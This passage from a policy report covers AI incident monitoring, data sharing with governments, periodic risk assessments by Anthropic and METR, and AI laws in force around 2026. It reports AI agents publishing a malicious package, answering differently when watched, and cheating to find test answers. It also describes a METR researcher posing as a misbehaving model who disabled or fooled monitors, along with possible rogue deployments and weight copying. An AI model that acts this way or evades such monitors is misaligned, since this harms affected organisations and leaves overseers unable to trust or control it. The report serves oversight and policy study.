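The harm often happens outside the conversation, as it does with phishing emails. Rao and colleagues note that Clio, a tool Anthropic uses to find patterns across many conversations, cannot establish for certain what a user intends.

Developers cannot see some uses of their systems at all. Privacy promises to business customers can limit what a developer may share or examine, and an employer's monitoring does not cover staff who use their personal accounts for work. Developers also cannot see how people use models that they download and retrain. One workshop participant cited altered models that produce sexual images of children, and said many organizations were not monitoring for this. In such cases, somebody else has to find the harm, such as the websites where people post the images.

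A developer can miss slow harm even when it has every conversation. Suppose ten in every 100,000 people develop a certain illness each year, and heavy use of a chatbot raises this to 11. A million heavy users would then have 110 cases a year instead of 100, but chance alone often moves such a number up or down by ten. Among 100 million heavy users, there would be 11,000 cases instead of 10,000, a difference far too large to be chance. But to detect it, someone would have to link chatbot use to medical records and find a fair comparison group, since people who are already unwell may talk to chatbots more.

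An agent may finish doing damage before anyone reviews the transcript. Mythos 5's malicious package was online for less than an hour, so a monitor that read each day's transcripts overnight would have helped only with the investigation. Monitors that block actions before they happen avoid this delay, but they have less time and context to decide, so they will make more mistakes than a careful review afterwards.

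A model might also behave better when it expects to be watched. When researchers asked Mythos 5 about the possible harm from its actions, it was more willing to admit the harm if they said no outside observer would see the answer. This result concerns the model's answers, not its actions, so it is only weak evidence that open monitoring could change the behavior it is supposed to measure.

### Sharing data with governments and researchers

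Outsiders could fill some of these gaps if they had more information. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) proposes that governments collect three kinds. The first is which companies and industries use each model, and developers and cloud companies hold much of this information. The second is how people use the resulting products, including known misuse, which the companies running those products can see. The third is what harm results. This information is scattered among users and other affected people, some of whom may not know that an AI system was involved.

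In *Position*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argue that governments should connect these sources so that they can trace harm to particular uses. Usage data would also supply the total number of uses, which the AI Incident Database lacks. If one hiring tool has 30 complaints from three million applications and another has ten from 100,000, the second has fewer complaints but ten times the rate. Pan and colleagues would like public registries to record how many systems are in use and how much work they do, so that researchers can calculate such rates.

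Most public records of incidents depend on what companies disclose and journalists report. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. One entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), has an AI-generated summary, covers three affected organizations, and dates the incidents from April to July. It omits the January case that Anthropic disclosed later.

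Governments do not always get more information than the public. Members of the US Congress complained in a letter on Rep. Casar's website that Anthropic had been unwilling to give them information they requested about its cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic was more forthcoming about the cases it disclosed in October, when it briefed the White House and the affected agencies. It left the organizations' names out of its public account, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This division seems reasonable, because an agency needs the details to repair its website and the public mostly does not.

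Privacy is the most serious objection to sharing usage data. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics. Stein and Dunlop themselves warn that government scanning of these conversations would limit political freedom, especially where governments are becoming more authoritarian. Removing names may not be enough to protect users. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that the times and details of an agent's activities can help identify its user. Summaries are safer but less informative. A monthly total might show that more people are asking about suicide, but not that the chatbot's answers get worse after the hundredth message in a conversation.

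Stein and Dunlop mention the narrower option of monitoring use only at businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. They also suggest that regulators require companies to give vetted researchers access. Much of their proposal does not require anyone to read private conversations. A regulator can use a form to learn which hospitals use a model or how many incidents its developer knows about. In Britain, credit card companies already give the national statistics office anonymized payment data, which it publishes for economic research.

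Companies also worry about trade secrets and lawsuits, which makes voluntary sharing unreliable. A developer that looks hard for incidents and publishes them appears more dangerous than a rival that does neither. Requiring both to report incidents would reduce that disadvantage, though the developer with better monitoring would still have more to report. Regulators would therefore need to ask how each company searches for incidents as well as what it has found.

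Monitoring also costs money and slows systems down, and some participants in NIST's workshops said organizations may avoid it for those reasons. A company with 100 million conversations a day can spread the cost of its classifiers and reviewers over all of them, while a small clinic running a downloaded model may have nobody who knows what to look for. Stein and Dunlop give the larger duties to big AI companies and to organizations that use AI where mistakes have serious consequences. The clinic would be one of these organizations if it let the model advise on treatment, and it would probably need outside help to monitor the model well.

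## Repeat the risk assessment on a schedule and meet the legal duties

Monitoring shows how one system is behaving, but a developer also has to judge whether its models, taken together, are still safe enough to keep using and improving. It does this in a risk assessment, which draws on test results, monitoring data and the state of the company's security. Developers have usually assessed each major model at launch. Some now also take part in periodic assessments that cover all their models, including unreleased ones.

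### Why an assessment expires

A risk assessment describes specific models, tools, users and safeguards on a given date. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that an advanced AI system's capabilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools and other software they connect to it. An assessment can therefore go out of date even if nobody retrains the model.

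The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that anyone can confidently limit the risk even a few months ahead. Cotra (2026) explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an increasingly powerful system might try to undermine human control.

If a company publishes a report every *T* months, and each describes the company as it was *D* months before publication, the latest assessment is always between *D* and *D* + *T* months old. With a report every six months and a delay of one month, it is between one and seven months old. If the length of tasks the company's models can complete doubles every four months, then by the time the assessment is seven months old, the models can complete tasks about 3.4 times as long (2^(7/4)) as they could when assessed. Publishing every three months, with the same delay, would lower that factor to two.

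Sudden events are harder to schedule for. Suppose something that would change the conclusions, such as a much better model or a serious break-in, happens at random about once every two months. The chance of six months passing without one is only 5% (*e*^−3). Nearly every six-monthly report would be out of date before the next one, so the developer also needs to reassess when such events happen.

### What each trigger misses

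| Trigger | What it is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Catching problems before the public has the model | Models the company never launches, and changes after launch |
| Fixed date | Covering everything at once, including old and internal models | Anything urgent that happens between dates |
| Jump in ability | Catching a dangerous model while it is still internal | New uses of an old model, and abilities that tests fail to reveal |
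| New tool or instructions | Catching changes to a system whose model stays the same | Tools that customers or attackers add themselves |
| Incident | Correcting a mistaken belief about safety | Harm that nobody notices, and the first case of anything |

A launch is the easiest trigger to enforce because everyone can see it. But a rule based on launch doesn't cover models used only internally, such as the main model behind the Hugging Face breach.

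A jump in ability could trigger an assessment of such a model, if people can agree that the jump has occurred. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how hard it can be to agree. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for models that automate AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026 was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

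Anthropic had also just changed the threshold's definition. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz considers the new wording acceptable but harder to follow. He expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but still seemed harmless, Anthropic or a rival would rewrite the threshold or find a reason to ignore it. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, but wants a much higher bar for doing so, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold.

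An incident can trigger an assessment only after somebody finds it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company discovered its January break-in about seven months later, in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR for an outside review.

A sensible arrangement is a full assessment on fixed dates and a shorter update whenever one of the other triggers occurs. Anthropic did something like this in April 2026, when it published a separate risk update for Claude Mythos Preview between two of its periodic reports.

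### From one model to the whole company

Anthropic began with a trial run, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the models the company had deployed by summer 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, they judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk of a model acting on its own in a way that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic published reviews by its own staff and by METR alongside the report.

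A broader Anthropic *Risk Report* (2026) followed in February. In one section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little catastrophic risk through automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the section did not adequately support this conclusion. This criticism of the argument doesn't imply that the risk was high.

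Meanwhile, METR was trying out an assessment of several companies at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. Each also told METR how staff used and monitored AI and how fast the technology was progressing. METR combined this with its own tests and public evidence. It wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on which confidential facts it could disclose, and then wrote the public report.

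METR organized the evidence by means (what harmful things the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would stop them). It concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to stop.

Inside access gave METR evidence it could not have got from a published report. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks at Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR therefore thought the models of the time would have found it very hard to do the same.

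METR considers this kind of periodic, company-wide assessment a much more promising way to assess misalignment risk than studying a single model at launch. The pilot covered internal use, which METR had argued in 2025 could be dangerous before any launch. METR expected its conclusion to become outdated quickly, because it predicted that rogue deployments would become substantially harder to stop within months. It tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

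### The limits of the pilot

Until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could withdraw from the pilot without METR disclosing it. Readers therefore cannot know whether a fifth company started and then left. If companies with worse results were more likely to leave, the published findings would be too favorable.

Companies could also remove or anonymize confidential details. METR noted these changes only when it judged the missing details highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting evidence was removed without a note.

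METR says it accepted these terms because it depends on good relations with the companies. This dependence affected the pilot's design and some smaller decisions. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither firmly established nor especially relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It still stands by its conclusions. The pilot was also more independent than some earlier work, because the companies had no right to approve the final report.

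### Anthropic's August 2026 report

The next Anthropic *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes the company's models as of 15 July. It covers three dangers: misalignment in high-stakes settings, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Roughly, a model is misaligned if it acts on reasoning that a fully informed person would find clearly objectionable. The report also describes how Anthropic reviews a model before staff use it.

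The report covers two unreleased models, which Anthropic calls Model 1 and Model 2. Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and the company planned to keep it for internal use. If Anthropic had assessed risks only at launches, it would have left out Model 2, which was probably its most capable model. The report does not cover Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released after 15 July.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic found the first of its own incidents on 24 July, nine days after the coverage date of its risk report, which suggests that it did not apply that date rigidly.

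According to Mowshowitz, the report's main claims pointed to a very low risk, but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain. The new rating does not mean that Anthropic had measured a particular increase in danger. Mowshowitz agrees with the rating but not with all the reasoning. Anthropic lists eight ways a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe, such as by copying itself to outside computers or by corrupting safety research, and argues that each is unlikely. Mowshowitz finds the list useful but thinks that dealing with eight known dangers gives little assurance against one nobody has thought of.

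He also objects that the misalignment section focuses on deliberate harm. Much of the damage in the Hugging Face case was incidental, because the agents broke things while looking for test answers. He doubts Anthropic's assurance that its monitoring would catch serious misbehavior, since the company had failed to notice that some of its cybersecurity tests were connected to the internet.

Even so, Mowshowitz, who was skeptical of these reports at first, now thinks they are worth having because Anthropic discloses alarming things it could have kept quiet. The Next Web considered the most serious disclosure in August to be that filters against biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats for eleven months. That failure was not tied to any one model's launch, so assessments done at each launch could easily have missed it.

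### What outside reviewers could check

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training.

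This affects how long the rating will last. A company that is safe because its models are weak becomes less safe as they improve, unless its safeguards improve as fast. Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's evidence fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not sure its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

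Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". METR's two November publications drew on much more private information. One was the review of the research-automation section, and the other, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

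| METR's work | What it could examine | What the companies could do |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, February to March | Internal models and confidential information from four companies | Withdraw silently or remove confidential details, but not veto the report |
| October review | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto or redact the review, though Anthropic did neither |
| November publications | Extensive confidential data from Anthropic | Redact confidential information, as Anthropic did |

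METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions in November, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is plausible, since details of how a company automates research could help its rivals. But without that evidence, the public has to trust METR's judgment on questions where METR says much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations.

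Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and outside evaluators try to verify or disprove them. Apollo Research, which studies AI systems that deceive their developers, warns that even evaluators with inside access may achieve little if they lack resources or the company ignores their findings. Cotra sees an earlier problem because companies do not yet make standardized claims that anyone could cleanly verify. A claim such as "the risk is low" is hard to disprove, but an evaluator could test "our monitors catch 95% of attempts to copy the weights" by making 200 attempts and counting how many the monitors catch.

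### What the laws require at each stage

The table lists the main duties at each stage as of early December 2026. The European rules in the first row cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The duties in the other rows apply to developers of the most advanced general-purpose models.

| Law | Start date | Before launch | Internal use | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
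| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Originally August 2026; the Commission has proposed delaying the high-risk rules | Prepare a monitoring plan | No separate duty in these articles | Collect data on performance throughout the system's life, and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Underlying duties since August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 | Give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on the model | Disputed for models that never reach the market | Update the assessment and report serious incidents |
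| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, and a report on each new model | Explain how the company manages the risk, and send the state regular summaries of its assessments | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework | Explain separately how the company manages catastrophic risk | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
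| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Duties similar to New York's | The yearly audit does not depend on a launch | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 |

In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Companies covered by Articles 72 and 73 therefore need to check which date applies to them.

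The code of practice is voluntary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that signing it is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own safety framework, though what would count as a violation is legally unclear. Illinois is the first US state to require yearly independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

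These laws require documents at launch and a report after an incident, and California and Illinois add duties at fixed intervals. But the definition of an incident can leave gaps. New York's does not cover the theft of model weights if no one has been hurt yet. The EU's code requires a report of any serious security breach, including the theft of weights, even if no one has been hurt. The report is normally due within five days.

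The American laws mostly require a company to explain its precautions for internal use, but let the company decide how strict they should be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework" contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the omission as necessary for flexibility. A company could thus publish a framework and remain free to give staff a model it would not release.

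The state laws may change. Calvin also criticized a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, because it would have overridden significant parts of state law. Anthropic had earlier helped California pass SB 53, which Amodei counts among the costly steps the company has taken for safety.

### Government testing before release

Government testing of models before release has depended largely on cooperation between agencies and developers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to give the US government's AI safety institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. By October 2026, companies including Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic describes its pledge as a promise to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, who need not be government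 employees.

The American government can still act forcefully after a launch, as it did when it restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. A test before launch might have found the weakness in Fable 5's filters without interrupting anyone's work.

In Britain, AISI tests leading models with their developers' cooperation, but not always before launch. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had both been released by the time of its July exercise. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

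### What companies promise

Many of these laws rely on companies' own safety frameworks, so the content of those frameworks matters. Stelling and colleagues graded 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a framework scored 0% if it did not mention the subject and 100% if it met the highest standard. Overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies already have examples to follow for many of the gaps in their frameworks.

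One of the weakest results was for committing to a process for identifying new kinds of risk, on which no company scored above 10%. Most frameworks concentrate on a few known categories, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Repeating an assessment every six months does not help much if it covers the same few dangers each time. A company that considered only cyberattacks and weapons in early 2025 could have kept repeating its assessment without checking whether its chatbot had begun to flatter people.

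The frameworks' wording often leaves companies free to do as they like. In many, the company "may consider" an important step, such as pausing development, and it is unclear who makes the final decision. All 12 frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. Without such a limit, a company can call its risk acceptable even after a careful assessment shows that the risk has doubled.

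Developers can also fail to do what they promise. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally publish them. An earlier draft of the framework included specific ability thresholds, but xAI removed them from the final version. Grok 4 exceeded the draft thresholds on cybersecurity tests.

The scores are a limited guide to safety. Stelling and colleagues graded documents and could not see what companies did internally, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly. They describe their standard as aspirational and admit that the grading involves judgment. Their organization, SaferAI, also helped write G42's framework, which came third. The study is also dated, because it used Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

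The replacement may not be stricter. Calvin says it abandons Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company cannot show that the risk is acceptable. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei again defended the change as a matter of flexibility.

### Objections to repeated assessment

Repeated assessment takes a lot of staff time. If 20 people spend two months on each report and the company publishes two a year, the reports take 80 months of work a year, equivalent to nearly seven full-time employees. A company with thousands of staff can spare that many, but they would be almost half the staff of a startup with 15 people. California and New York deal with the problem by reserving their heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

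For a large company, the scarcer resource is probably expertise, because the people who can assess a model's security are often the ones who should be improving it. Reusing unchanged parts of a report would help, but Mowshowitz found that almost all of the 186-page August report was meaningfully new, so Anthropic could not have saved much by copying from February. Anyone still relying on the February report by then would have been badly out of date.

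Another objection is that a company can write these reports without changing anything it does. The vague frameworks and the redaction of METR's best evidence give this some support. Part of the answer is that assessing risks can uncover problems, as it did with Anthropic's January break-in. Reviewers can also disagree with the company, as METR did when it found parts of Anthropic's case inadequate in both the February and the August report. The reports are most likely to be useful when outsiders can test their claims and the company has to respond to what they find.

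A company might also use the promise of later assessments to justify launching a model before the company understands its dangers, arguing that the next report is only three months away. That may be reasonable if the model might give rude replies, but not if it might contribute to an epidemic.

METR does both kinds of assessment. It evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in the same period in which it published its four-company report. An assessment after launch gives real protection only if it can lead the company to restrict or withdraw a model. Anthropic kept Model 2 internal, which shows that a company can forgo a release, though the reason may have been that the model was too specialized to sell rather than safety. Before launch, a developer should write down which later findings would make it withdraw the model, and name someone with the authority to withdraw it who isn't responsible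 for meeting the sales target.
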